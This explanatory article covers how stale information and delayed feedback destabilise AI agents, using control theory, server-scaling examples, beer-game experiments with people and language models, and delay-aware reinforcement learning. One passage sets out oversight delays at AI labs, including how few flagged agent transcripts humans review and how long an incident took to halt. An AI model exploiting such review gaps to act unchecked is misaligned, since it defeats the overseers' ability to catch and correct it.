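# Stale world models and delayed feedback in AI agents

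## Feedback, delay and out-of-date information

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out. It acts on what it last learned about its surroundings, and people correct it only after they have seen what it did. Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a configuration file. The agent reads the file at 10:00. At 10:20 a colleague saves a new server address in the same file. At 10:30 the agent saves its own version, which is based on the 10:00 text, replacing the new address with the old one. No error message appears, and the colleague finds out the next morning, after the service has sent its data overnight to a machine that nobody uses any more.

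Every change the agent made was correct for the version of the file it had read. The damage occurred because half an hour passed before the agent wrote to the file, and the mistake then went unnoticed for most of a day.

The case is invented, but each part of it is common in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of unbroken work in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. People also edit the code that agents work on. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found user changes in 59.0% of a public collection of coding sessions. When three coding agents wrote directly to one shared file in an experiment in *Aegis OS* (2026), only the last writer's change survived. Agents do often avoid this loss. In *Ring-0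 by Default* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues made a newer edit to a file that each of three commercial coding agents was working on. The model preserved the edit in all 99 valid runs, either by reading the file again or by appending to it, although two of the three products had no check that would have stopped an overwrite.

### The feedback loop

The agent works in what control engineers call a feedback loop. It observes the state of something, decides what to do, acts, and observes the result. Cruise control in a car, for example, measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and gives the engine more fuel when the car slows down on a hill. The difference between the wanted and the measured value is called the error, and the controller acts to shrink it. Control without feedback is called open-loop control. A boiler on a timer works this way, burning for its set hour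 whether the house is cold or hot.

Feedback lets a controller work well without a full description of the thing it controls. A car's cruise control needs no information about a hill, because it can respond to the drop in speed that the hill causes. This works only if the measured speed still describes the car when the engine responds. Delay is the time between an event and the moment a response to it takes effect. During the delay, the controller has no more information about that event than a boiler timer, which follows a fixed schedule and measures nothing but time.

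Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, write an AI agent into this picture as a set of equations. In simplified form, the central one is

u(t) = π(I(t − τ)).

Here u(t) is the action at time t, and π is the rule the agent uses to choose it. I is all the information the agent has: measurements, its own memory, tool results and messages from people. The delay τ is the time the agent needs to compute its decision. For the configuration file, τ is 30 minutes, so the write at 10:30 is based on the information the agent had at 10:00.

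In these equations, a tool's delay adds to the agent's reasoning delay. If a search takes 20 seconds and the agent then reasons for 40 seconds, it acts on results it requested a minute earlier. The search engine's index may be even older.

### What a language-model agent is and where its world model sits

A language model by itself only produces text. *DUCTILE* (2026) adopts the definition that a large language model (LLM) agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for coding agents. The user's request goes to the model, which either answers or calls a tool, for example to read a file or run a test. The software around the model executes the call, adds the result to the text so far, and runs the model again, until the model returns a final answer. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, an average request took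 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. This process contains all four steps of the feedback loop. Tool results are the observations, the model's output is the decision, and the next tool result shows what the action did, provided that the agent checks it.

An agent's world model is everything it treats as true about its surroundings. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) distinguishes three places where a language model's knowledge can be stored, and the knowledge in each goes out of date in a different way.

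A model's weights, the numbers set during training, hold general knowledge, such as the usual layout of a configuration file or the functions a software library offered at that time. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the difficulty of updating this knowledge selectively as a central limitation. Engineers have no way to replace one fact in the weights that is as simple as correcting one line in a database.

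The context is the text the model can see during the current task: instructions, file contents, tool results and the model's own earlier output. *Phronix* (2026) explains that a model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the surrounding software puts back into this text. A value that the agent has read therefore stays in the context unchanged. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an agent reads the value v0 and someone then changes it to v1, the agent will use v0 in every later step until it reads the value again or receives a message about the change. This happened with the server address.

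Finally, memory consists of notes that the agent stores outside the model and loads in later sessions. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that pays a friend back for dinner. It looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account, sends the money and stores the account in memory. If the friend later changes accounts, the note still accurately records what the agent saw and still fits the next request, so nothing in the note shows that it is out of date.

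### Age and staleness

Information's age is the time since someone observed it. Information is stale when it is no longer true in a respect that matters to the action. A year-old value for the Earth's mean radius is still usable. A share price from one minute ago may already be stale for a trader about to place an order, but it is good enough for a journalist describing the market roughly. So staleness depends on how fast the fact changes and on what the agent means to do with it. Lyu and colleagues mention an agent that scans a file before another agent adds a line of log output to it. The scanned copy is out of date but not stale, because nothing the agent plans depends on the new line.

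Communications engineers have worked on measures of this kind for over a decade. *Information Latency* (2026) traces the research to a 2012 paper by Kaul, Yates and Gruteser, which introduced the "age of information", the time since the source generated the latest update the receiver has. The receiver can compute it from a timestamp and a clock. *How Far Back in Time a Digital Twin Reflects the State* (2026) objects that the measure ignores the content of updates. It therefore does not show whether the receiver's information is still correct, since it gives the same age to an hour-old share price, which may have changed, as to an hour-old figure for the Earth's radius.

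Several later measures try to fix this. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (2019) proposed a penalty that grows only while the receiver's information is wrong. The penalty can grow in proportion to the time spent in error, grow exponentially where wrong information quickly becomes dangerous, or start only after a tolerable period. *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025), a survey, adds that counting missed updates can make more sense than measuring elapsed time when the source changes slowly.

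In the configuration file example, the agent's copy at 10:30 is 30 minutes old, has been wrong for 10 minutes, and is one version behind. Now suppose that the colleague saves another change at 10:25, and that the agent receives the 10:20 version at 10:30. The age of incorrect information is still 10 minutes, because the agent has been continuously wrong since 10:20. But the version it has just received was correct until 10:25. *How Far Back in Time a Digital Twin Reflects the State* proposes measuring the time since the agent's current copy was last correct, here 5 minutes, and calls it the "age of staleness".

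All the measures that look at correctness are hard to use in practice. To work out how long its copy of the file has been wrong, the agent would have to know the file's current contents, and then it would no longer need the measure. The agent can measure the copy's age with a clock, but it has to estimate anything beyond that.

### Three delays and their usual scales

The longest delay is in the model's weights. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Companies release a model some months after its cutoff, and people may keep using it for a year or longer, so this delay runs from months to years. The agent can learn about events after the cutoff only through its context or memory.

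Reasoning and tool calls take from well under a second to hours. Zhu and colleagues measured them in 4,265 sessions from the daily work of 43 developers with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex:

| Interval | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One model call | 5.7 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| One tool call | 0.3 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| A whole request | 38 seconds | 44 minutes |
| Wait for the user's next message | 1.4 minutes | 13.9 hours |

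The typical request ends before much can change, so out-of-date information is a problem in the rare long ones. How rare those are depends on who is using the agent. Anthropic studied a far larger and more mixed group of users and found a similar median length of about 45 seconds, but only about one stretch of work in a thousand reached 45 minutes. The developers in Zhu and colleagues' sample were using agents to build and evaluate research systems, which probably involves more long-running jobs than most people's work.

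Human oversight has the widest range of delays. Someone who watches the screen can stop an agent within seconds. The last row of the table gives a rough idea of the delay when people do not watch, although it includes breaks and sleep as well as reading and thinking, and most of those messages will not have been corrections. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the oversight delay for agents that work inside AI companies into three parts: from the agent's action to an automatic warning, from the warning to human review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system raised a warning within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, so nearly nine tenths of the delay came after human review had begun. According to the paper, monitors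 at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review only about 50 of them, after automated filtering. Those reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, though a surge of warnings could lengthen the wait.

In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, an average step (one model call with its tool calls) took about 28 seconds. At that pace, an agent would take about 350 steps between its mistake and the end of the OpenAI run. Whether a correction at that point is too late depends on the intervention window, the time during which a correction can still prevent or undo the harm.

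### A single outdated action and a series of late corrections

Delay does harm in two ways, and it is worth keeping them apart because a cure for one may do nothing for the other.

A single action can be wrong because the world has changed since the agent observed it. The overwritten file is one example, and a payment to an account that a friend has since closed is another. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) formally defines a stale action for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Let v(a, s) be 1 if action a is valid on screen s, and 0 otherwise. The action is stale if v was 1 for the screen the agent observed but is 0 for the screen on which the action lands.

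In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested a simple case in which an agent has to click on a moving balloon. The agent picked the right spot in the picture it had, but the balloon had moved by the time the click arrived, and at the higher speeds the agent never hit it. Chen and Wang then replaced the old position with the latest one just before commitment, the moment after which the chosen action can no longer change. Success rose from 0% to 100%, with the same response time. Only the position had to be updated in this task, and Chen and Wang stress that other timing failures need other remedies. If the world changes after commitment, for example, newer information comes too late, and the action has to arrive sooner.

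Repeated corrections can also make things worse, because each one responds to an error that earlier corrections are already fixing. Suppose an agent must keep ten servers running but only six are up. Once a minute, it counts the running servers and orders enough starts or stops to reach ten. Each order takes three minutes to take effect. The agent counts six servers at minutes 0, 1 and 2 and orders four more each time, so eighteen are running by minute 5. At minutes 4, 5 and 6, it orders the removal of four, eight and eight servers, a total of twenty, though only eighteen are running.

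Every count in this example was correct and fresh, so counting again just before each order would have changed nothing. The agent failed to account for orders already on their way. It could have waited three minutes before ordering again, ordered only a small part of the shortfall each time, or subtracted the pending orders from the shortfall. Control engineers call a loop unstable when its corrections make the error grow, and Eslami and Yu list an AI agent's reasoning time among the things that can bring a loop closer to instability. They support this with a mathematical argument and simulations, but did not study agents in use.

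A shorter delay helps against both kinds of harm. When the delay can't be shortened further, an agent about to take a single irreversible step should check the current state first. Making the step smaller helps little, since half a payment to the wrong account is still an error. An agent making a series of corrections, however, often needs to make smaller ones.

People who correct agents face the same two problems. If the colleague with the lost server address restores yesterday's copy of the file the next morning, that copy will be out of date, and restoring it will erase any changes others have saved since.

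## How delay turns correction into oscillation

Suppose an agent manages a fleet of servers and has 100 too many. It receives a report of the surplus each round and removes that many servers, or adds servers if the report shows a shortage. With fresh reports, the agent removes 100 servers in the first round and is done.

Now let every report be one round old. The surplus has been 100 for a while, so the first report is still right, and the agent removes 100 servers. The next report describes the round before, when there were still 100 too many. The agent removes another 100 and is now 100 short. The report after that describes the moment when the number was right, so the agent does nothing. Only then does it learn of the shortage. Counting a shortage as a negative surplus, the rounds run

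100, 0, −100, −100, 0, 100

and then repeat without end. With reports two rounds old, the swings grow:

100, 0, −100, −200, −200, −100, 100, 300, 400

Four rounds later the agent is 700 servers short. The number it needs has not changed, and its own corrections cause every swing.

In the earlier example of an agent that wanted ten servers, the counts were current but the orders took time to fill. The arithmetic is the same if the counts are out of date and the orders are filled immediately. The online course chapter *Delay and delay margin* explains that in a linear loop, where twice the error produces twice the response, engineers can treat all the delays as a single combined delay.

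### How large a correction can be

The agent can live with old reports if it removes only part of the surplus they show. Call that fraction the gain, k. If x(t) is the surplus in round t and the reports are m rounds old, then

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k · x(t − m).

*PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies this equation as it arises in neural network training. Training repeatedly corrects a network's weights using a measured slope, called the gradient. Some ways of splitting the work across many processors make the gradient several steps old by the time it is used. The paper proves that the error stays bounded only up to a gain of 2 · sin(π / (4m + 2)).

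The formula comes from finding the gain k at which the swings neither shrink nor grow. A wave that advances by an angle θ each round changes by 2 · sin(θ/2) times its height per round. The correction must supply this change, so k = 2 · sin(θ/2). It must also point the opposite way from the surplus m rounds ago, which requires θ = π / (2m + 1). One full swing then takes 4m + 2 rounds, which is six when m is 1, as in the series above.

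The limit is stricter if the agent should never overshoot. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) gives it as m^m / (m + 1)^(m + 1), where m is the age of the reports in rounds and is at least 1.

| Age of the report | Largest stable gain | Largest gain without overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 rounds | 2 | 1 |
| 1 round | 1 | 0.25 |
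| 2 rounds | 0.618 | 0.148 |
| 3 rounds | 0.445 | 0.105 |

At the stability limit, the swings stay the same size, as they did for the agent with reports one round old and a gain of 1. Just below the limit, they shrink slowly. With reports two rounds old and a gain of 0.5, for example, the surplus falls from 100 to −75, rises to 56, and drops to −41, and the agent doesn't stay within ten servers of the target until round 38. With a gain of 0.14, it never overshoots and is within ten servers by round 10, almost four times sooner.

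Yang and colleagues tested their limit on a regression problem with twelve variables, and training broke down where the formula predicts. To prevent this, they shrink each step in proportion to the delay. A later paper, *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier* (2026), argues that large language model pretraining can tolerate gradients that are one step old. The delay appears in the paper's error bound only multiplied by the step size, so halving the step size offsets a doubled delay.

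### Phase lag and the delay margin

Many controllers act continuously rather than in rounds, and control engineers analyse them by following a wave around the loop. If the surplus rises and falls as a sine wave with angular frequency ω, one full cycle lasts 2π/ω. A delay τ leaves the height of this wave unchanged and moves every peak later by τ. Expressed as an angle, this shift is ωτ and is called the phase lag. In *Recitation 11*, notes for an MIT course, Frazzoli (2010) gives the example of a wave with a period of 10 and a delay of 2.5, where the lag is a quarter cycle, or 90 degrees. The same delay shifts a wave with a period of 100 by only 9 degrees.

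A correction is supposed to oppose the error, but if it arrives half a cycle late, the error has changed sign and the correction adds to it. If the corrections are large enough to amplify the resulting oscillation on each pass around the feedback loop, it grows, and if they are small enough that it shrinks on each pass, it dies away.

The critical case is therefore the crossover frequency, at which a wave comes back at exactly its original size. The phase margin is the extra lag that would complete the half cycle at this frequency. Since a delay adds a lag of ωτ, the longest extra delay the loop can bear is

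delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency.

For the servers, suppose the agent removes them continuously, at a rate of k times the surplus it sees:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ).

The agent sets a rate of removal, and the surplus is what builds up from that rate over time. Building up in this way divides the height of a wave by ω and delays it by a quarter cycle. A wave therefore returns at k/ω times its original size, which makes k itself the crossover frequency. A quarter of a cycle is already gone, so the phase margin is the other quarter, π/2 radians. The delay margin is π/(2k), and the loop is stable only if

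kτ < π/2 ≈ 1.57.

At the limit, the oscillation has a period of exactly four times the delay. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) gives the same result. If a quantity that an agent controls swings with a period of roughly four times a known delay, the agent's own corrections are a likely cause.

The continuous formula also approximates the limits for an agent that decides once a round. The agent holds each decision for the whole round, which adds about half a round of delay. Setting τ to m + ½ gives limits of 1.05, 0.628 and 0.449 for reports one, two and three rounds old. The exact values are 1, 0.618 and 0.445.

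To find out when the surplus shrinks without overshooting, suppose it fades at a steady rate s, as e^(−st). Putting this into the equation gives s = k · e^(sτ), which rearranges to

kτ = sτ · e^(−sτ).

The right-hand side is largest when sτ = 1, where it equals 1/e. A smooth decline is therefore possible only if kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.368. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes three ranges of kτ. Up to 1/e, an error that starts constant falls steadily to zero. Between 1/e and π/2, the error changes sign repeatedly, but the swings die out. Beyond π/2, the swings grow without limit.

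When reports arrive ten minutes late, the agent can remove up to 15.7% of the reported surplus per minute before the loop becomes unstable, but only 3.7% per minute if it must not overshoot. At that lower rate, the surplus eventually shrinks by about 63% every ten minutes. A controller of this simple kind can't shrink the surplus faster without overshooting unless it uses a predictor, a model that estimates the current surplus from the old report.

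### Strong reactions shorten the delay a loop can bear

In the server loop, doubling the gain halves the delay margin. In other loops, the delay margin can shrink by a larger factor than the gain grows. *Delay and delay margin* gives an example in which a tenfold increase in gain cuts the delay margin from 3.49 seconds to 0.296 seconds, nearly a factor of twelve, because the crossover frequency rises tenfold and the phase margin also shrinks from about 100 to 85 degrees.

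A strong reaction can look harmless in a test without delay. Frazzoli gives the example of a process that settles by itself with a time constant of one second. Without delay, the loop is stable however strongly the controller reacts. With one second of delay, it is stable only if the gain, which measures the strength of the reaction, is below 2.26. An agent tuned in a simulator with instant responses could fail in the same way when real tools respond slowly.

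A weak enough reaction can keep the loop stable however long the delay. Suppose surplus servers shut themselves down at a rate of 10% per minute, and missing ones return at the same rate. If the agent corrects less than 10% of the reported surplus per minute, waves of every frequency shrink each time they go around the loop, so there is no crossover frequency at which delay could cause instability.

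Increasing the delay can sometimes restore stability. *Time Delays in Control Systems* (Mirkin, 2024) describes a lightly damped oscillator with delayed feedback that is stable for delays below 0.25 time units, unstable from there to 3.78, stable again up to 5.60, and unstable at all longer delays. In the second stable range, the push arrives more than half a cycle late and again works against the movement. An engineer would hardly want to rely on this range, but it shows that the delay margin marks only the first loss of stability. Mirkin adds that any loop with a nonzero crossover frequency is unstable at all delays beyond some finite value.

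### People and language models in the beer game

The best-known evidence on how people cope with such delays comes from the beer game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each keep a stock of beer and order more from the next player up the chain. An order takes at least four weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but cannot deliver costs $1.00.

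Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed games played by students and executives. The only outside change in each game was that customers went from buying four cases a week to eight in week 5. Players could not talk to each other, and only the retailer saw what customers bought. Each player put a dollar into a pot for the team with the lowest costs. Of 48 games, Sterman kept the 11 with reliable records, which left 44 players.

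The teams' costs averaged ten times the benchmark, which was the lowest cost that a simple ordering rule could reach with the information the players had. The true optimum was too complex to calculate. Orders and stocks swung with an average period of 21 weeks, and the swings grew along the chain toward the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. The factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than eight.

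To find the cause, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α · (target − stock − β · orders on their way).

Here α is the gain, and β is the share of outstanding orders the player counts. In simulations, the best value for both was 1. A player who counts every outstanding order can safely close the whole gap each week. The players' average β was only 0.34, so they ignored about two thirds of the beer they had already ordered. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. Most players blamed outside events for the swings.

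Uncertainty about demand did not fully explain the swings. They persisted even when Croson and Donohue (2006, *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*) told all players how demand was distributed and removed the usual business reasons for uneven ordering.

Researchers have since given the game to language models. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) recommends it as a test because it turns a simple decision into a coordination problem with delayed feedback. The most informative results so far come from Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*. They ran four-company chains in which one model made the decisions for every company, each as a separate agent. Orders took four days to arrive, or three at the factory, and demand varied randomly from day to day. The prompt listed the orders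 on their way and never mentioned the beer game. The comparison was a formula that counts all outstanding orders and tops up to a fixed target:

| Who places the orders | Extra cost over the formula, without a typhoon |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% |
| Sterman's rule with the average human values | 116% |

All four models did better than the simulated human rule, and the best came close to matching the formula. The two Claude models lost money mainly by holding too much stock. These results come from ten demand sequences per model, with reasoning effort set to low. Joo and colleagues kept the delays fixed for the language models, so the experiment does not show how much more delay each model could have handled.

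The models coped worse with a warning that a port might close. Three of the four chains ordered roughly two to four times the extra stock needed to cover the expected shortage. If the port then stayed open, the chains could no longer cancel their orders, and for twelve days all four carried 1.3 to 3.8 times the surplus of a chain that had ordered only enough to cover the expected shortage.

It is less clear whether language models neglect outstanding orders as people do. Earlier studies reviewed by Joo and colleagues found that the models do not fully count these orders. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a similar simulation, the agents did mention incoming shipments in their written reasons. All three types of agent still amplified demand up the chain, largely because they let stock run down and then reordered in big lots. One retailer ordered 18 units three times in a row, then 12, then nothing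 for two rounds, then 24 twice, although nothing in the game made large orders cheaper.

### Moving and waiting

People who steer distant machines often avoid the problem by acting less frequently. Frazzoli mentions spacecraft and planetary rovers, where communication can take several minutes. Under a move-and-wait strategy, the operator makes one small move, stops, and waits until the picture shows the result before making the next.

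The agent with server reports two rounds old could do the same. It would remove 100 servers in the first round and ignore the next two reports, because both describe the fleet before the removal. The third report would show a surplus of zero, so the agent would make no further changes. When the agent waits like this, each move is based on a report that reflects the previous move, so any gain below 2 is stable again.

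If a rover needs 50 moves and each picture takes ten minutes to come back, waiting for the pictures adds more than eight hours. The operator also can't respond to anything that happens during each wait, so the strategy suits a rover that can stay parked between moves much better than a moving car.

A language-model agent usually moves and waits without being told to, because it receives each tool's result before its next step. It loses this protection when a tool returns a result before the work is finished, as when a cloud service confirms an order for new servers minutes before they are running. If the agent immediately counts the running servers and orders again, it behaves like Sterman's diner.

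### Adding up an agent's delays

The framework of Eslami and Yu applies this theory to agents that can also change their own methods as they work. They add up six delays: the time to compute an action, to get an answer from a tool, to adjust the controller's settings, to choose a strategy, to rearrange the workflow, and to revise the goal. Call the largest value of this sum τ. If the error would shrink at a rate γ without delay, and each second of delay lowers that rate by β, then the error still shrinks as long as

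γ > βτ.

Switching between strategies makes the condition stricter. Imagine an agent that tries to repair a slow website, sometimes by adding servers and sometimes by rerouting traffic. Either method would work if the agent stuck to it, but each change of method causes some disruption. Let ν be the largest factor by which one switch can increase the measure of the error. Over a time T, the error shrinks by a factor of e^(−(γ − βτ)T). If the agent switches on average once every D seconds, the switches can multiply the error by ν^(T/D) over the same time. The shrinking wins if

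D > ln ν / (γ − βτ).

This is a limit on the average, so an occasional quick switch does no harm. Eslami and Yu simulated a small system with estimated values of γ = 0.609 per second, ν = 2.2 and β = 2.5. Their formula then gives:

| Total delay | Rate at which the error still shrinks | Minimum average time between switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0.609 per second | 1.3 seconds |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.359 per second | 2.2 seconds |
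| 0.2 seconds | 0.109 per second | 7.2 seconds |
| 0.24 seconds | 0.009 per second | 88 seconds |

When the delay exceeds 0.244 seconds, there is no guarantee, however rarely the agent switches. The median model call in Zhu and colleagues' sessions took over twenty times as long, so a language model could not work inside this loop with any guarantee. It might still supervise a process that takes hours to change.

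With no delay, the simulated system became unstable when the time between switches fell below about 1.2 or 1.35 seconds (the paper gives both figures), close to the predicted 1.3. Longer delays moved this threshold in the expected direction. Delay, switching and adjustments to the controller's settings all reduce the same stability margin. For one stable run with a delay of 0.03 seconds, Eslami and Yu start with a margin of 0.609 and subtract 0.120 for adjustment, 0.075 for delay and 0.197 for switching, which leaves 0.217.

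They also describe a way to enforce the minimum time. The agent keeps a score that compares two strategies. It switches to the first only when the score rises above h, and back to the second only when the score falls below −h. If the score can't move faster than M per second, at least 2h/M seconds pass between switches. With h = 0.2 and M = 0.1, the minimum is four seconds.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that each strategy works by itself and that delay slows the recovery by at most βτ, a bound the framework does not derive. It covers only a single agent and leaves out misunderstandings between people and the agent. Eslami and Yu concede that the constants may be hard to establish for a language model, and leave methods of estimating them to future work.

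Under these assumptions, the condition is also sufficient for stability but not necessary, so an agent that fails it may still be stable. The gap between the guaranteed limit and the true one depends on the method of proof. In the simple loop from earlier, Haskovec's general method guarantees a smooth decline for kτ up to 0.347, while the true limit is 0.368. The gap could be much wider for the agent framework, because adding up all six delays overstates the total whenever some of them overlap.

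## Acting on a prediction of the present

The agent with server reports two rounds old could work out the current surplus for itself. The report gives the surplus two rounds ago, and the agent's own records show what it has removed since. If u(t) is the number of servers it removes in round t, its estimate of the present surplus is

x̂(t) = x(t − 2) − u(t − 2) − u(t − 1).

In the first round nothing is pending, so the agent removes 100 servers. The next two reports still show a surplus of 100, but the agent subtracts the 100 it has already removed and does nothing. The surplus is gone after one round. When the agent received the same reports but did not subtract, it was at one point 700 servers short. A beer-game player who counted every outstanding order would make the same calculation.

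Unlike an agent that moves and waits, the predicting agent uses every report, so it can remove a new surplus as soon as a report shows it.

The estimate depends on a model of what the agent's actions do. Suppose every two removals also take down a third server that depended on them, so that each action is 1.5 times as strong as the model assumes. The surplus then runs

100, −50, −50, −50, 25, 25, 25, −12.5

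and so on, halving and changing sign every three rounds. At twice the assumed strength it alternates between 100 and −100 and never settles.

The agent's rule makes its three latest removals add up to the surplus in the report. If each removal is really g times as strong as assumed, those three rounds change the surplus by g times that amount:

x(t + 1) = (1 − g) · x(t − 2).

The error therefore shrinks as long as g is between 0 and 2. Without prediction, an agent whose reports are equally old becomes unstable once its gain times the strength of its actions exceeds 0.618. A more cautious predictor can tolerate larger errors in the assumed strength of its actions. If the agent removes only half of the predicted surplus each round, the loop stays stable until the actions are 2.56 times as strong as assumed.

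### The Smith predictor

Otto J. M. Smith published the general form of this idea in 1957, for industrial processes with long delays. Mirkin describes its structure, which works as follows:

1. An engineer designs a controller C for the process as it would be without the delay.
2. A model of the process, also without the delay, receives every command u and immediately computes the result, P·u.
3. The predictor holds back a copy of this result for the length of the delay, τ, and compares it with the real measurement y. If the model is exact and nothing else disturbs the process, the two agree.
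4. The predictor adds any difference to the undelayed result, and the controller acts on the sum.

To see what this does to stability, take a motion of the form e^(st), which dies away if the real part of s is negative and grows if it is positive. Delaying such a motion by τ multiplies it by e^(−sτ). The controller therefore acts on

ỹ = P·u + (y − P·e^(−sτ)·u).

The real process produces y = P·e^(−sτ)·u. If the model is exact, the bracket is zero and ỹ = P·u. The controller opposes what it sees, so u = −C·ỹ, and a motion can keep itself going only if

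1 + P·C = 0.

A controller acting directly on the late measurement instead has the stability condition 1 + P·C·e^(−sτ) = 0. The predictor removes the delay from this condition, so the engineer can make the controller as strong as a process without delay would allow, although the result of each command still arrives τ late.

With an imperfect model M and an assumed delay σ, the condition becomes

1 + M·C + C·(P·e^(−sτ) − M·e^(−sσ)) = 0.

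The last term brings the delay back, and its size depends on how far the model is from the process. A wrong delay can do as much damage as a wrong model. Suppose the server reports are really three rounds old, but the agent still subtracts only its last two removals. In the fourth round it receives one more report of 100 surplus servers, has already struck its first order off the list, and removes another 100. The surplus runs

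100, 0, 0, 0, −100, 0, 0, −100, 100, 0, −100, 200

with ever larger swings. Overestimating the delay by one round also makes the loop unstable. With the underestimate, the agent can restore stability by removing less than about 68% of the predicted surplus each round. In practice, then, an engineer who is unsure of the delay has to give back part of the speed that prediction gained.

### Unstable processes and state prediction

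Smith's original predictor fails when errors in the process grow by themselves. For example, suppose an uncorrected surplus grows by 10% a round, and one extra server appears that the inner model has no record of. The model receives only commands, so nothing corrects it, and the gap between model and reality also grows by 10% a round. The predictor adds the gap from two rounds ago, which is about 17% smaller than the current one. The controller therefore holds the predicted surplus at zero while the real surplus keeps growing. After 50 rounds, the agent's estimate is off by about 20 servers.

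The remedy is to start again from the latest report each time. If the surplus multiplies by a each round and the reports are m rounds old, the estimate is

x̂(t) = a^m · x(t − m) − [u(t − 1) + a·u(t − 2) + … + a^(m−1)·u(t − m)].

The first term carries the old state forward, and the bracket contains the effect of the actions taken since. Suppose a = 1.1, a report from two rounds ago shows a surplus of 100, and the removals since then were 30 and then 40. The old surplus would have grown to 121, the removal of 30 now lowers it by 33, and the estimate is 121 − 33 − 40 = 48. An unrecorded server can distort this estimate for only two rounds, because after that it appears in the report.

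For a process with several interacting quantities, *a* becomes a matrix, and in continuous time the sum becomes an integral. Mirkin shows that with an exact model, the loop has the same stability condition as one without delay, even if the process is unstable. He also answers the common objection that prediction is reckless by explaining that the formula is ordinary feedback on a complete description of the delayed process. That description has to include the commands that have not yet taken effect, which the controller knows because it sent them.

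### Learning to act under delay

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to choose in each situation, often without a formula for the process. Researchers use the same complete description there. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) defines it for a delay of Δ steps as

x(t) = (s(t − Δ), a(t − Δ), …, a(t − 1)),

where s is the last state the agent observed and the a's are its actions since. According to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this enlarged state contains everything the agent can know at that moment, so in principle an ordinary learning method can find the best behaviour.

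The number of enlarged states grows quickly with the delay. If a robot can be in 100 places and has four possible moves, a delay of two steps gives 100 × 4² = 1,600 enlarged states. A delay of ten steps gives about 105 million, far too many to try one by one. Some methods avoid this by acting on the last observed state alone, which works quite well in some tasks. Others learn to estimate the present state and choose an action for it.

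*Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues, 2024) takes the second route with Dreamer-V3, a program that learns a compressed internal state and how actions change it. In one version, the model starts from the last known internal state and predicts the effect of each pending action, and the program acts on the result. In another, the program receives the old internal state together with the list of pending actions. One of the paper's methods scored up to 250% better than a naive use of the same kind of model. The delay does not corrupt the model's training data, because the program can wait for the matching observation before it stores an action.

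Rolling forward one step at a time compounds errors, because each step starts from the errors of the one before. If every step adds an error of 1% and enlarges earlier errors by 20%, a forecast is off by 7% after five steps and by 187% after twenty. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) trains a network to estimate all the missing states at once from the enlarged state, and proves a bound on performance loss that grows much more slowly with the delay.

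A model can also be accurate and still give a wrong forecast, if the actions it assumes are not the ones that take effect. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Execution Gap*, studied this in TD-MPC2, a controller that tries out plans in a learned world model and normally sends only the first action of the best plan. When a command arrived late or not at all, the simulated robot did something the plan had not included. Wen, Chen and colleagues left the model unchanged and sent the whole plan each time, so that the robot could continue with it until a newer one arrived. The table gives scores as a share of the score without disturbances:

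| Disturbance | First action only | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Random delays | 30.5% | 78.3% |
| Bursts of delay | 21.5% | 60.5% |
| Lost commands | 23.2% | 60.1% |
| Commands out of order | 35.8% | 94.2% |

Here the robot's behaviour moved closer to the forecast. A simpler buffer of planned actions did almost as well on average (71.7% against 73.3%), so most of the gain came from having a plan to fall back on.

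### Robots that plan for the moment of execution

The largest recent body of work on compensating for delays concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models are too slow to choose each movement separately, so they produce chunks, each a series of actions covering up to about a second. The robot carries out part of one chunk before switching to the next. While the model computes, the robot can stand still or continue with the old chunk. If it continues, which engineers call asynchronous execution, it will have moved by the time the new chunk is ready.

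*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists delays for robots that take 50 actions a second. They range from zero or one step on fast local hardware to 13 steps over a slow cloud connection.

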